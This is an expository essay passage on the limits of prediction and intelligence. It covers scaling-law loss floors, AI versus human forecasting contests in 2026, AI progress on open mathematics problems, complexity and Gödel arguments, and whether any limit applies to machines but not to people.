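*Artificiality's First Exam* (Hernández-Orallo, 2026) tested much newer models on a similar skill. Each question gives the start of a sequence, such as the first letter of each chemical element's symbol, and asks for the next five terms. A question's difficulty is the smallest possible sum of two numbers: the length in bits of a hint that lets a small reference model answer it, and the logarithm of the number of tokens that model uses. This is a version of a measure Leonid Levin proposed in the 1970s,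 which adds the logarithm of a program's running time to its length. Unlike Kolmogorov complexity, Levin's measure is computable.

Across 51 questions and twelve models, the correlation between difficulty and success was −0.79. The test's ability scores had a correlation of 0.76 with a general index of AI capability, based on the ten models on both. The difficulty ratings came from a model much weaker than most of those tested, so they were not just a record of what strong models find hard. But the length of the hint alone gave a correlation of −0.78 with success, so counting running time added almost nothing. Even a measure of how surprising the visible terms were gave −0.68. For the one kind of puzzle tested, the number of bits in the missing explanation predicts well how hard that explanation is to find.

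### The irreducible loss

If ability comes from compression, the entropy of text might seem to set a limit on it. Researchers estimate this limit with scaling laws, formulas that predict a model's loss from its size and training data. A common one is

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β,

where L is the log loss per token, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The other values come from fitting the formula to many training runs. As N and D grow, the last two terms shrink towards zero and the loss approaches E, the irreducible loss.

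In principle, E estimates the entropy of the text, but in practice it depends on several choices. Legal contracts are more predictable than poems, so a different mix of text gives a different E. Longer tokens carry more information each, which raises E when it is measured per token. E is also higher for a model given only the preceding page than for one given the whole book up to that point. Loss from patterns that the training method can never learn also counts toward E. For example, pages of pseudorandom digits would add about 3.32 bits per digit to the loss, even though a short program could print them all.

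The estimate also depends on how researchers fit the formula. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues, who built Chinchilla, put E at 1.69 nats per token, or about 2.4 bits. In *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues refitted the formula to data they had recovered from one of Hoffmann's graphs and got 1.82 nats, or about 2.6 bits. For a model with Chinchilla's size and amount of training, the new fit reduces the remaining gap to the floor by about a third, from about 0.36 bits per token to 0.23.

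*Reading Without a Reader* fits the losses of its six Pythia models very well with a formula that has no floor. Under that formula the loss would eventually fall to zero, but halving it would take about 2,200 times as many parameters. Real text presumably has a floor, but models far above it give little information about where it is. *Know Your Limits* (2025) points out that a more efficient compressor would also give a better estimate of the entropy, so the estimates should improve along with the models.

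Even an exact value for E would not set a minimum error rate for useful tasks. Suppose a textbook contains the sentence "The product of 37 and 43 is 1,591." No reader could know that the writer would pick 37 and 43, so those two numbers add about 13 bits to any predictor's loss. The answer adds nothing for a model that can multiply, but a weaker model might only narrow it down to 64 equally likely numbers, which adds 6 bits. Learning to multiply would cut the weaker model's error rate on these problems from 98% to zero. If one such problem appears in every 10,000 tokens, though, the average loss would fall by only 0.0006 bits per token, which is too little to notice next to a floor of 2.4 bits.

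Most of the irreducible loss probably comes from choices like 37 and 43, which only the writer could have known. This loss limits performance when the task is to predict those choices, just as someone who knows that a coin lands heads nine times in ten will still be wrong about one toss in ten. But people rarely need a machine to guess what an unknown writer will say next. They want it to find the fault in an engine or prove a theorem, and for that it needs to learn the parts of the text that follow from other parts.

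Much of today's training does not aim at a low loss on text. Genewein and colleagues report that the later stages, which often reward a model for succeeding at artificial tasks, have begun to use as much computing power as the original text prediction, or more. This training could make a model better at proving theorems but worse at predicting web pages. Huang and colleagues left such models out of their comparison because they are no longer general-purpose compressors of text. Their correlation therefore covers only part of what makes current systems capable.

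### Whether the shortest hypothesis is the best

The computer scientist Michael Timothy Bennett disputes the idea that learners generalise well because they compress. In *The Optimal Choice of Hypothesis Is the Weakest, Not the Shortest* (2023), he argues that a learner should choose the weakest hypothesis that fits the data, meaning the one that rules out the fewest possibilities, however long it is.

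A visitor has seen a shop open at nine from Monday to Friday. The rule "It opens at nine" is shorter than "It opens at nine on weekdays", but the longer rule is weaker because it doesn't cover weekends. If the shop opens at eleven on Saturday, only the longer rule is still true.

Bennett proves that if all tasks are equally likely, no other way of choosing a hypothesis does at least as well as choosing the weakest on every task and better on some. In his experiments on binary arithmetic, the weakest hypotheses generalised between 1.1 and 5 times as often as the shortest.

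He is right that a short hypothesis does not necessarily generalise. Length depends on the language, and anyone can shorten a hypothesis by giving it a one-word name. But his proof treats all tasks as equally likely. The no-free-lunch theorems make a similar assumption and are much weaker without it. If tasks with simple rules are more common, a preference for short hypotheses may do better.

Bennett's argument is also a stronger objection to choosing the single shortest hypothesis than to AIXI, which weighs many hypotheses together. In the case of the shop, AIXI would give some weight to both rules, and would assign a lower probability to the shop being open at nine on Saturday than on Monday. If he is right, engineers will have a reason to build learners that favor weak hypotheses, as the programs in his experiments already do.

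## How much room lies between human performance and the limits

A machine can outperform people at a task only if people have missed some regularities or cannot work out what the known ones imply. Forecasts of AI therefore depend more on how far human performance falls below the limits than on whether limits exist.

### The case for low ceilings

In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that most real tasks leave little room to outperform people. They expect AI to keep getting more capable indefinitely, but they think few cognitive tasks are like chess, where machines are far better than people because fast calculation matters so much. They expect many other tasks to have a high "irreducible error", which no forecaster can remove because the events themselves are partly random, and they think people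 already perform close to that limit. In slides for the World Bank, Narayanan uses chess to illustrate a computational limit on people, writing to illustrate an intrinsic limit, and medical research to illustrate a limit on knowledge.

They make the testable prediction that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, especially if the people work in teams and have simple automated tools. They predict the same for persuading people to act against their own interests. They admit it is unclear how much allowance to make for minor human faults such as poor calibration. A forecaster is well calibrated if, for example, about 70% of the events they call 70% likely actually happen. A machine might beat people just by being better calibrated, without knowing any more about politics.

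Narayanan and Kapoor also deny that AI is more intelligent, in any useful sense, than people with AI assistance. This comparison makes their position easier to defend but less informative. They accept that in chess, a person working with an AI can hardly do better than defer to it. If the same were true of forecasting, a person with an AI would match the AI by copying it, and we would learn nothing from the tie about how much room there had been above unaided human performance.

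Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, takes a more mixed view in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), which lists "intrinsic complexity" among the things that limit what extra intelligence can achieve. He thinks even an incredibly powerful AI could predict a chaotic system only marginally further ahead than today's people and computers can. The list also includes missing data. Particle physicists have plenty of theories and too few measurements to choose between them, and he doubts that superintelligent physicists would do drastically better, except perhaps by getting a bigger accelerator built sooner.

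But he thinks more talented researchers could make the major discoveries in biology at least ten times as fast, partly because those discoveries often came long after they became possible. Biologists had known about CRISPR, part of the immune system of bacteria, since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise they could use it to edit genes. Delays like this suggest there is room to improve on human performance, because biologists were held back by the lack of an idea.

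### A floor for forecasters

Suppose every event in some set has a true probability of 0.7. A common way to score a forecast is by its squared error. The outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, and the error is the square of the difference between the forecast and the outcome. A forecaster who always states a probability of q has an expected error of

0.7 × (1 − q)² + 0.3 × q² = 0.21 + (q − 0.7)².

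The best choice is q = 0.7, which gives an error of 0.21. A forecaster who always says 0.8 gets 0.22, so even perfect knowledge of the odds would reduce that forecaster's error by less than 5%.

The difference would also take a long time to notice. The perfect forecaster does worse than the one who says 0.8 by 0.05 when the event happens and better by 0.15 when it doesn't. The average advantage is 0.01 per question, but it typically varies by about 0.09. Over 100 questions, the worse forecaster would score better roughly one time in nine. The expected advantage would reach two standard errors, a common threshold for ruling out luck, after about 340 questions.

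However, 0.21 is the floor only for forecasters who can't tell the events apart. Suppose half of them really have a probability of 0.95 and the other half 0.45, and someone finds out which are which. That person's expected error is

(0.95 × 0.05 + 0.45 × 0.55)/2 ≈ 0.15,

which is far below the supposed minimum. The high-speed camera pointed at a coin-tosser's thumb lowered the floor in the same way. So a claim that forecasters of elections are near the limit is partly a claim that no useful facts remain for them to find, and a score of 0.22 can't establish that.

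### The contests of 2026

The true probabilities of elections and wars are unknown, so nobody can calculate the floor for them. As Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* explains, a raw score means little because it depends on how hard the questions are, and anyone could get a perfect score by predicting sunrises. Organisers can only compare forecasters with each other.

The forecasting website Metaculus runs the Metaculus Cup, a contest open to people and machines. An AI agent from the company Preseen came third in the spring 2026 contest. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that by 20 August, AI agents held first place and five of the top ten places in the summer contest. That contest ended in September, and AFP reported in October that AI systems had finished first and second. No AI had won before. De Neufville, a forecaster who has worked with Preseen,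 thinks these contests are more like exhibitions than strict tests. Coming first in a large field takes luck as well as skill.

Metaculus also runs a more careful comparison between a team of ten professional forecasters and a team of the ten best AI forecasting bots. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) gives the bot team's average score per question in each season. Zero means the teams did equally well, and a negative score means the professionals did better.

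| Season | Bot team's score |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.03 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The summer result is a statistical tie. If the teams were equally good, luck alone would produce a gap at least that big 93.5% of the time. That figure implies a standard error of about three points, so the true gap could easily be six points in either direction.

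The professionals still did better individually. Four of the ten beat every bot, and the professionals took six of the top ten places, down from nine in the spring. The choice of bots may also make the machines look better than they are. According to *FutureEval Spring Results*, the spring team was made up of the bots that finished in the top ten of a field of 173, and some of them probably got there by luck. In the summer, a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08.

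A different test gave a similar result in July. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with outstanding records of prediction. Good Judgment, which sells forecasts by human superforecasters, disputes the claim of parity in *Not So Fast*. It says it hasn't found AI models to be as good in its own work for clients, though its sample is small.

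*The Copier Line* points to a weakness in the benchmark. Some of its questions come from prediction markets, where people bet on events, and forecasters see the current market price. Of 527 forecasters, 442 scored worse than the price they saw, and none demonstrably beat it. A program that repeated the price would therefore score about as well as the best forecasters.

### A ceiling or a passing moment

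*AI Is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, lists their prediction about forecasting among those that events have refuted or soon will refute. That was premature, because a tie with a team of professionals is not a meaningful lead. But the tie doesn't confirm their view either. Two teams will tie if both are close to the best possible score, or briefly if one is improving quickly and passing the other.

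The scores so far fit both explanations. The bot team gained almost 19 points between the second quarter of 2025 and spring 2026, then only one point by the summer. The slowdown could be the start of a plateau, but Wilson finds the latest change too small to distinguish from chance, and the uncertainty is wide enough to allow for several points of real improvement.

If there is a ceiling just above the professionals, new bots will keep tying with them even as the models improve at other tasks, and the best bots will increasingly give the same probabilities. If there is more headroom, the bot team's score will become positive and keep rising. Bots will also start to beat market prices, which would be especially good evidence because a price already combines what many people know. With a standard error of about three points a season, a steady three-point lead would take four or five seasons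 to establish.

Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* gives about 70% odds that AI forecasters will far outperform the best human forecasters. It responds to Daniel Reeves, who co-wrote a 2010 study in which prediction markets beat simple statistical models by only 3% on sports and 6% on box-office revenue. Perhaps those models had already captured nearly everything that anyone could predict.

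The reply is that sport is a special case. Leagues use salary caps and similar rules to keep teams evenly matched, because predictable winners would drive viewers away. The markets' squared error on sports was only 0.04 lower than the error from always guessing 50%. On Metaculus, where most questions are about geopolitics, the professionals' error is 0.13 lower than the error from always guessing 50%. So the ceiling for sports, if there is one, doesn't apply to world events.

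The same essay gives a rough guess at the remaining headroom by assuming that AI will improve on people by as much as some earlier advance improved on what came before. On a scale where professional forecasters score about 35 and perfect foresight scores 100, three such comparisons put the best possible AI at 56, 65 or 85. The highest figure comes from chess. When a computer first beat the world champion in 1997, a one-pawn handicap would have put people back in front. Computers can now give up about 2.4 pawns.

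To show what these scores would mean in practice, Astral Codex Ten imagines events that a market prices at 50% and that do in fact happen. The best AI would on average have given them 54%, 56% or 62%. That sounds like very little, but the average hides how far the AI would move from the market on each question. Suppose it says 64% for half of all the events priced at 50% and 36% for the other half, and is right about the odds. Of the events that happen, 64% come from the first half, so its average forecast for them is

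0.64 × 0.64 + 0.36 × 0.36 ≈ 0.54.

An average of 54% can therefore mean that the market price is wrong by 14 percentage points every time. An average of 62% would mean an error of about 25 points, a big difference to anyone deciding whether to insure a factory. The comparisons are very rough, as noted in the essay. They are stronger evidence that a modest improvement on human performance would be valuable than that one is possible.

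De Neufville has a more direct reason to expect some room for improvement. AI agents have faults that look fixable, such as being unable to read certain web pages. They can also do research in half an hour that would take him a week. For one question, Preseen's agent read Amharic election results in documents from Ethiopia's electoral board. A human forecaster could have had these translated but would seldom bother. Some of the error that looks irreducible may be due only to the time and effort it takes to look things up.

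### Predicting how a child's life will go

The best evidence for a low ceiling comes from attempts to predict individual people's lives. In a test described in the 2020 paper *Measuring the Predictability of Life Outcomes with a Scientific Mass Collaboration*, Matthew Salganik and colleagues gave 160 research teams data on American families from a child's birth to age nine, with nearly 13,000 variables. The teams had to predict six outcomes when the child was 15, including school grades, eviction and whether a parent would lose a job.

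The best models explained only about 20% of the variation in grades and in material hardship, and about 5% in the other four outcomes. A model that explains 20% of the variation still has a typical error 89% (√0.8) as large as that from guessing the average for every child. Simple models with four variables did almost as well as the best models.

When so many teams try different methods and get similar results, they have probably come close to the lowest error their shared data allows. But the teams had only about 2,000 families with known outcomes to learn from, and no information about anything after the child was nine. A teacher who saw the child's homework at 14 could surely predict the grades better. More data of that kind might lower the minimum error a great deal, or might not, since some outcomes depend on accidents that nobody could foresee.

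Even so, the study supports a practical version of Narayanan and Kapoor's view. A welfare office often has only a few records about each family and must decide now, so replacing its statistical model with a far more intelligent one might change very little.

### Open problems in mathematics

Mathematics has no irreducible error of this sort, because whether a proof is correct doesn't depend on chance. Its limits come from undecidability, since no program can determine for every mathematical statement whether it has a proof, just as no program can solve the halting problem.

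Some short theorems therefore need enormously long proofs. If a computer could calculate, from the length of any theorem, a maximum length for its shortest proof, it could find out whether a statement has a proof by trying every possible proof up to that length. No program can do this for all statements. So for any formula a computer can evaluate, however fast it grows, some theorems need proofs longer than the value it gives for the theorem's length.

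Many of the most famous open problems turned out not to be like this, though so many mathematicians had failed to solve them that it was reasonable to suspect they were, or that they had no proof at all. djbinder (2026), in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, counts 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems as resolved in the six months before December 2026, during a wave of AI results. That is more than were resolved from 1992 to 2025, and the rate is over 60 times the average for that period. Levent Alpöge, an Anthropic employee working with the company's internal models, resolved the Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859, on 20 November.

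Among the top 300 problems, djbinder finds that counterexamples make up a fifth of AI results, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade. So most of these AI results did not come from a fast computer searching until it found a counterexample.

In October, OpenAI published results on 372 of about 4,000 open problems it had given a model, according to *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026). The model fully solved 63% of the 372, or about 234, and solved special cases of another 27%. Each result took an average of about three hours of ordinary ChatGPT Pro computing, which Leech and colleagues very roughly price at $100 to $1,000. So a machine could prove, in a few hours, some results that specialists had tried and failed to prove.

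The model made no publishable progress on more than 3,600 of the problems. Undecidability doesn't explain why it failed on those in particular. Some may have no proof, while others may need a better model or just more time, and the theorem can't be used to tell which are which. People had long failed to solve the problems that the model did solve, which showed that those problems were hard for people but didn't show how close people were to a limit.

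### Hard in the worst case

Complexity theory might seem to give a more useful limit than undecidability, because it concerns problems that computers can solve, but only with a lot of work. The writer Ramez Naam has argued from complexity that AI will not improve explosively. If the work doubles each time a problem grows by one unit, a machine a thousand times faster can handle a problem only ten units larger. On this view, a much more powerful mind would get only slightly further than people do.

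In *Complexity no Bar to AI*, the writer Gwern answers this argument mainly by pointing out that the theorems usually concern exact answers in the worst case. The travelling salesman problem, for example, is to find the shortest route that visits every city on a list and returns to the start. With 25 cities there are about 3 × 10²³ possible routes, and a computer checking a billion a second would need about ten million years to check them all. Yet programs have found the shortest route through as many as 85,900 cities. By 2007, they had also found a route through 1.9 million places around the world that was at most 0.05% longer than the shortest possible.

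None of this contradicts the theory. Some lists of cities may still be too hard for every program, but a delivery company's list probably isn't one of them, and the company can accept a route slightly longer than the shortest one. It can also change the problem. In Gwern's example, a warehouse owner puts barcodes on the floor so that the robots can always locate themselves without needing to see as well as a human worker.

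Theorems about how work grows with problem size also leave out the speed of each step, which matters here as it does for rule 30. Gwern quotes Scott Aaronson as saying that to defeat humanity, robots would need only "imperfect heuristics better than the imperfect heuristics" that people got from evolution.

A small advantage on each task can also add up to a large one. Someone who wins 51% of even-money bets has almost no edge on any one of them, but has about a 98% chance of being in profit after 10,000 equal bets. So even if the headroom in forecasting is as small as the difference between 0.22 and 0.21, an AI that made thousands of decisions a day could gain a lot from it. The AI still couldn't reliably foresee the future, but Naam's argument depends on small advantages having small consequences.

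### Steering without predicting

All these comparisons measure how well someone can predict or solve something, while an agent usually wants to bring something about. Gwern cites Freeman Dyson's paraphrase of John von Neumann: "All processes that are unstable we shall control." Several readers made the same objection to Heninger and Johnson's argument about chaos. One pointed out that people try to forecast the weather better but also find ways to cope with whatever weather comes. For example, people who build on high ground don't need to know which year the river will flood.

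An agent that can't avoid an unstable system can sometimes hold it steady with frequent small corrections. Suppose errors grow fivefold at every step, as they do in pinball. A controller can measure the ball's position to within 0.1 mm and push the ball back towards the intended path.

| Steps between corrections | Largest error before the next correction |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 mm |
| 3 | 12.5 mm |
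| 5 | 31 cm |

With a correction after every step, the ball stays within half a millimetre of its path for as long as the controller keeps working. A forecaster who measured the ball once and did not intervene could predict its position for only a few steps. The controller only needs to predict one step ahead, so quick reactions can make up for a short prediction horizon. Engineers use fast feedback this way to confine the turbulent plasma in experimental fusion reactors.

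Instability can even reduce the push needed to steer the ball, because a push of 0.1 mm moves it 31 cm five steps later. But to aim such a push, the controller has to know the ball's position to much better than 0.1 mm. One of the readers said that an agent can control a system only as far as it can predict it.

The main answer to the argument from steering is that steering needs continued access. In the example, the ball could be almost anywhere five steps after the last correction. Another reader of Heninger and Johnson concluded that if human minds are chaotic enough, an AI could not set someone on a course and leave them to follow it. On this view, the AI would have to keep intervening, and a trip to the countryside without a phone might be enough to end its influence. But nobody knows how chaotic human minds are, and people sometimes hold on to a false belief for decades after one conversation.

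Other agents can also undo the steering. Someone who opens a window slightly to cool a room will fail if a thermostat keeps turning up the heating. The thermostat is far less intelligent than the person, but it cancels the cooling because it checks the temperature every minute. A superintelligence that tried to move a market with one well-chosen trade would have a similar problem if thousands of traders were reacting to the price.

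Brief access is enough if the agent can leave behind something that makes the corrections. After an engineer installs a thermostat and leaves, the room stays at the chosen temperature until someone changes the setting.

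## Whether any limit holds for machines but not for people

Machines cannot use the room for improvement above human performance if some limit keeps them below the human level. Such a limit would have to apply to machines but not to people. One way to test an argument that machines cannot do something is to replace "machine" with "human brain" and see whether the conclusion still follows. If it does, the argument does not distinguish machines from people.

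Most of the arguments so far apply to brains as well as machines, because they don't depend on what the predictor is made of. A brain cannot find the outcome of an irreducible process without working through its steps, and it cannot measure a pinball's position more precisely than the jostling of atoms allows. It does no better than guessing when its performance is averaged over all possible problems. Legg's proof that a very general predictor must itself be complex also applies to brains, provided a computer could in principle do what they do.

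The substitution test cannot show that machines will match people. The speed of light limits both a sprinter and a car, but they are not equally fast. Even if a limit applies to both people and machines, machines might still fall short for some other reason, such as a lack of suitable data.

### Limits on every agent

Genewein and colleagues list six kinds of limit on artificial superintelligence, by which they mean a system that outperforms large groups of human experts at virtually every task. Some come from physics. No signal travels faster than light, and a finite space with finite energy can hold only so much information. Experiments that nobody can simulate accurately have to run in real time, and building things takes energy and materials. An agent may also lack the measurements it needs, or face a problem that takes too much computation or that no algorithm can solve.

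All six limits apply to people too. If a drug trial has to follow patients for five years, a faster thinker still has to wait five years for the result.

Some of the physical limits are also far above anything a brain does. Landauer's principle, for example, sets a minimum energy for erasing one bit, about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules at body temperature. A brain runs on about 20 watts, enough for 7 × 10²¹ erasures a second. If each of its 10¹⁴ connections carries ten signals a second, it handles 10¹⁵ signals a second, about seven million times fewer than the number of erasures its power would allow.

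Genewein and colleagues point out that it is hard to tell from their list whether a superintelligence could accomplish a particular task, such as curing ageing, simulating a whole human brain or restoring the pre-industrial climate.

Wolpert, the physicist behind the no-free-lunch theorems, proved another limit of this general kind in *Physical limits of inference* (2007). For any device that makes predictions, there is some yes-or-no question about its universe that it cannot be guaranteed to answer correctly.

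Suppose an engineer connects a lamp to a computer. At noon, the computer must answer yes or no to whether the lamp will be on at six. The wiring turns the lamp on at six if the answer was no, and keeps it off if the answer was yes. The computer will be wrong whatever it answers, no matter how much information or computing time it has. Legg used the same method to construct sequences that his predictors get wrong.

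Wolpert's proof works without the lamp. In a deterministic universe, some possible states of the world at six follow from the computer answering yes at noon, and others follow from it answering no. If the computer is asked whether the world at six will be in one of the states that follow from a no, either answer will be wrong. The proof does not rely on chaos or quantum physics, so even in a deterministic universe, the all-knowing intelligence that Laplace imagined could not reliably predict everything if it was part of that universe.

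People fail in the same way, since nobody can correctly answer yes or no to the question "Will your answer to this question be no?" In Wolpert's main examples, the device includes the scientist who programs the computer and interprets its output. *Constraints on physical reality arising from a formalization of knowledge* (2017) presents similar restrictions on what any physical agent can be sure of observing, controlling or remembering.

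This limit seldom matters in practice. A bystander who hears the computer's answer at noon can easily predict what the lamp will do, and Wolpert accepts that the questions a device must fail on are often ones nobody needs it to answer.

### Whether brains can do what mathematics cannot

Landgrebe and Smith claim an exemption for people. They hold that the human brain can respond adequately, "without any preparation", to the non-ergodic systems that they think nobody can model. They call this ability intelligence.

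People's brains let them cope with a society without an adequate mathematical model of it, so a machine might cope without one too. Landgrebe and Smith can avoid this conclusion only if people have some other way of coping that no machine could share. Rapaport asks whether they have in mind a "mysterious, vitalistic ability", but they defend a strict form of materialism, which rules that out.

Even if nobody can write down a model of a system that has an ability, engineers may still be able to build that ability into a machine. Brains evolved without anyone writing down a model of them. Engineers who train a neural network don't write down a model of the skill they want, either. They choose a design and a goal, and the training adjusts the parameters.

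Landgrebe and Smith expect trained networks to fail when circumstances change. This is testable, but their own evidence is mixed. They say that AI-written code has very high error rates and often ignores its context, citing outages at Amazon in March 2026 as an example. But they add in a footnote that language models are "very effective and efficient" at software engineering if someone carefully reviews the output. Companies also review the work of human programmers.

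The phrase "without any preparation" also exaggerates what people can do. A paramedic at an unfamiliar kind of accident has had years of training and a lifetime's experience of bodies, roads and frightened people, while a two-year-old, who lacks that preparation, would be no help.

Landgrebe and Smith also argue that intelligent behavior requires the whole system to work, since drugs and illnesses that disturb only part of the brain impair thinking. This is good evidence that those parts matter in a brain, but not evidence that a machine must have them. Similarly, a petrol car won't run with a broken fuel pump, but an electric car doesn't need one.

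### Penrose and uncomputable physics

The mathematical physicist Roger Penrose thinks that conscious understanding depends on undiscovered physics that no computer can simulate, which could set people apart from computers. He thinks this physics may be connected with the collapse of the quantum wave function, in which a system with several possible states ends up in one. Genewein and colleagues mention his proposal as an exception to the widely accepted conjecture that a Turing machine can simulate any physical process that uses finite resources.

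Penrose's main argument for it, in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989), and *Shadows of the Mind* (1994), uses Gödel's incompleteness theorem. In outline, it goes like this:

1. Suppose a program F can prove everything that a human mathematician could ever prove, and nothing else.
2. Gödel showed how to construct a statement G that is true if F is consistent (never contradicts itself), but that F then cannot prove.
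3. The mathematician can see that G is true.
4. So the mathematician can do something that F cannot, which contradicts the first step.

The third step is the weak one. To see that G is true, the mathematician has to know that F is consistent, and therefore that their own reasoning could never lead to a contradiction. Mathematicians make mistakes and cannot be sure of this. If they can assume it anyway, a machine can too: it can add the consistency of F to its axioms and then prove G. Zhang notes that a stronger set of axioms always leaves further statements undecided, but the mathematician would have the same problem.

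Philosophers have long answered such arguments by applying them to people. For example, Roger Penrose can't believe the sentence "Roger Penrose cannot consistently believe this sentence" without contradicting himself, though everyone else can see that it is true. *Definitively Identifying an Inherent Limitation to Actual Cognition* (2019) presents a more rigorous version, a theorem adapted from one of Gödel's results to apply to real people.

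Penrose could be right about the physics even if his argument from Gödel fails. To show that people have an advantage over machines, he would need evidence that some physical process is uncomputable, that brains use it, and that it lets them do something no computer could do. No experiment has shown any of this. In 2000, the physicist Max Tegmark calculated that the quantum states in Penrose's proposal would break down in the brain within about 10⁻¹³ seconds, far too soon to affect neurons, which take about a millisecond to fire. Stuart Hameroff, who developed the proposal with Penrose, disputes the calculation.

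If Penrose were right on every point, the limit would apply to computers but not necessarily to other machines. Engineers could try to build a device that uses the same physics as the brain. People would still have limits, because Wolpert's theorem applies even to devices that can compute more than any Turing machine.

### Whether anyone can learn human behavior from data

*Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (van Rooij, Guest and colleagues, 2024) accepts that thinking is a form of computation but argues that nobody can create a human-like mind by machine learning in a realistic amount of time.

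Van Rooij and colleagues imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who has perfect data and can use any learning method, including ones nobody has invented yet. Each example in the data pairs a situation with something a person might do in it. Dr. Ingenia has to find a program, below a certain size, that gives human-like responses slightly more often than random choice would. The method doesn't have to succeed every time. They prove that the task is still intractable, meaning that the resources it needs become astronomical as the situations get more complex.

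The proof relies on a problem that the computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara showed in 2022 to be intractable under standard assumptions. The task is to determine, from an unlimited supply of yes-or-no questions and their answers, which of two cases holds: either a short, fast program gets every answer right, or no short program does noticeably better than guessing.

Suppose that Dr. Ingenia had a fast learning method. Anyone could run it several times on Hirahara's questions and test the resulting programs on new questions. If one of them did noticeably better than guessing, the first case would have to be true. If none did, the second would almost certainly be true. This would solve Hirahara's problem quickly, so the learning method cannot exist.

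Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that human-like AI is astronomically unlikely within the next few decades. They call existing systems "decoys" that seem human only until someone tests them rigorously.

Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, finds a gap in the proof. Dr. Ingenia's data are supposed to describe human behavior, but the proof requires a method that works on any data a fast program could generate, including Hirahara's questions. The theorem therefore shows that no fast method can learn all such data, but leaves open whether a fast method can learn human behavior.

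The same reasoning would rule out tasks that computers can already do. Guerzhoy points out that replacing human behavior with the task of recognising the objects in ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, would leave the mathematics of the proof unchanged. But neural networks learned to do this well in 2012. The proof would even apply to learning to tell dark pictures from bright ones.

Human behavior also has a lot of structure that a learner can use, such as the rules people follow when they play chess. A method with suitable inductive biases could learn such behavior quickly and still fail on Hirahara's questions.

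Guerzhoy considers whether some part of human behavior might be hard enough to learn that the proof could be repaired. People can encrypt messages with pencil and paper, and a learner who never sees the secret key may be unable to predict the results. But this failure is not interesting, and other people would fail in the same way. The task might become easy if the data included each step of the person's working. Guerzhoy does not claim to have proved that human-like AI is possible.

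Children are a further problem for the argument, because they learn to behave like people in a limited time and partly from examples. Van Rooij and colleagues could reply that evolution has given children a good starting point, so they only have to learn how people behave, not how to predict arbitrary data, but a machine also only has to learn how people behave.

Even a sound proof would limit only how well machines imitate people, not how capable they are. A machine can be very good at chess or multiplication without doing either as people do. Van Rooij and colleagues also worry that psychologists will mistake AI systems for explanations of the human mind, and *Combining Psychology With Artificial Intelligence* repeats this concern. The worry is reasonable whether or not the theorem holds, since we learn little from a chess program's victories about how a person chooses a move.

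### What people inherit

People start with advantages, even if no theorem shows that machines can't have them too. Human genes come from billions of years of evolution, while a neural network usually starts with random parameters.

The size of the genome limits how much people can inherit this way. It has about 3 billion letters, and each takes two bits to specify because there are four possible letters, so it contains at most 6 billion bits, or 750 megabytes. That has to include the instructions for livers and bones as well as brains. It comes to about 0.00006 bits for each of the brain's 10¹⁴ connections, so the genome cannot list them individually. It must contain rules for growing a brain that can learn.

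The genetic differences between people and other apes take up even less space. The human and chimpanzee genomes differ in about 35 million single letters, which would take roughly 40 megabytes to list. Longer insertions and deletions would add some more.

The small size of the human genome is evidence against the idea that a human brain is incompressible at birth. A model with a trillion parameters, at two bytes each, takes up more than 2,000 times as much space as the genome. Anything an adult brain contains beyond what it inherited has to come from experience, which machines can have too.

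But the figure of 750 megabytes is less useful to engineers than it looks, because the genome works only inside a living cell, whose chemistry acts as the programming language. Running the genome on a computer would require simulating that chemistry, which might be impossibly slow. A short program can also be very hard to find, and natural selection had billions of years and enormous numbers of organisms to find this one.

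But engineers don't need to find the same program. Language models learn from text written by people who already had the benefits of evolution and culture, so a model can learn that cliffs are dangerous without an evolutionary history of its own.

### Learning from fewer examples

A child who hears 20,000 words a day hears about 73 million by age ten. Meta trained Llama 3, a language model released in 2024, on about 15 trillion tokens, which is well over 100,000 times as much language.

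Part of the difference is that Llama 3 learned far more law, chemistry and computer code than any ten-year-old knows. Children also take in much more than words. By one estimate, a human retina sends the brain about 10 million bits a second, or 72 terabytes over the roughly 16,000 hours that a child is awake before the age of four. As plain text, 15 trillion tokens take up slightly less than that. But children who are born blind also learn to talk, so visual input can't be the main reason that children need so few words.

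No known theorem prevents a machine from learning as efficiently as a child, and the limit AIXI sets on learning from data applies equally to a brain.

It is harder to say how much the gap has narrowed. Genewein and colleagues report that the computation needed to train a model to a given standard has fallen by about two-thirds a year for a decade, and perhaps faster in recent years. But a method that needs less computation may need just as many examples. Genewein and colleagues also cite an estimate that developers will run out of high-quality text later this decade, which gives them a strong reason to look for methods that need less of it.

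### Skills that nobody writes down

In a newer argument, Landgrebe and Smith claim that nobody could ever provide a machine with suitable training data for practical intelligence, the kind people use without being conscious of it.

Nobody can learn to ride a bicycle just by reading about it. Children learn by trying and get information from every wobble. A robot with sensors in its joints can record its own wobbles. In 2023, a drone called Swift, from the University of Zurich, won 15 of its 25 races against three champion human pilots. It had learned to fly mainly by trial and error in a simulator, so the pilots didn't need to put their skill into words.

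Racing a drone is a narrow skill that is easier to simulate than plumbing or nursing. Practice with real pipes and patients is slow, and mistakes can be expensive or dangerous. This may delay machines for a long time in some jobs, but the data they need can exist.

### Learning on the job

People keep learning as they work, but most language models stop changing after release and rely on notes and recent messages to keep up with events. Suppose a model can take in a million tokens at a time, or about 750,000 words. If its job involves 20,000 words of reading and conversation a day, it will reach that limit in 38 days. After that, it has to leave things out or work from summaries.
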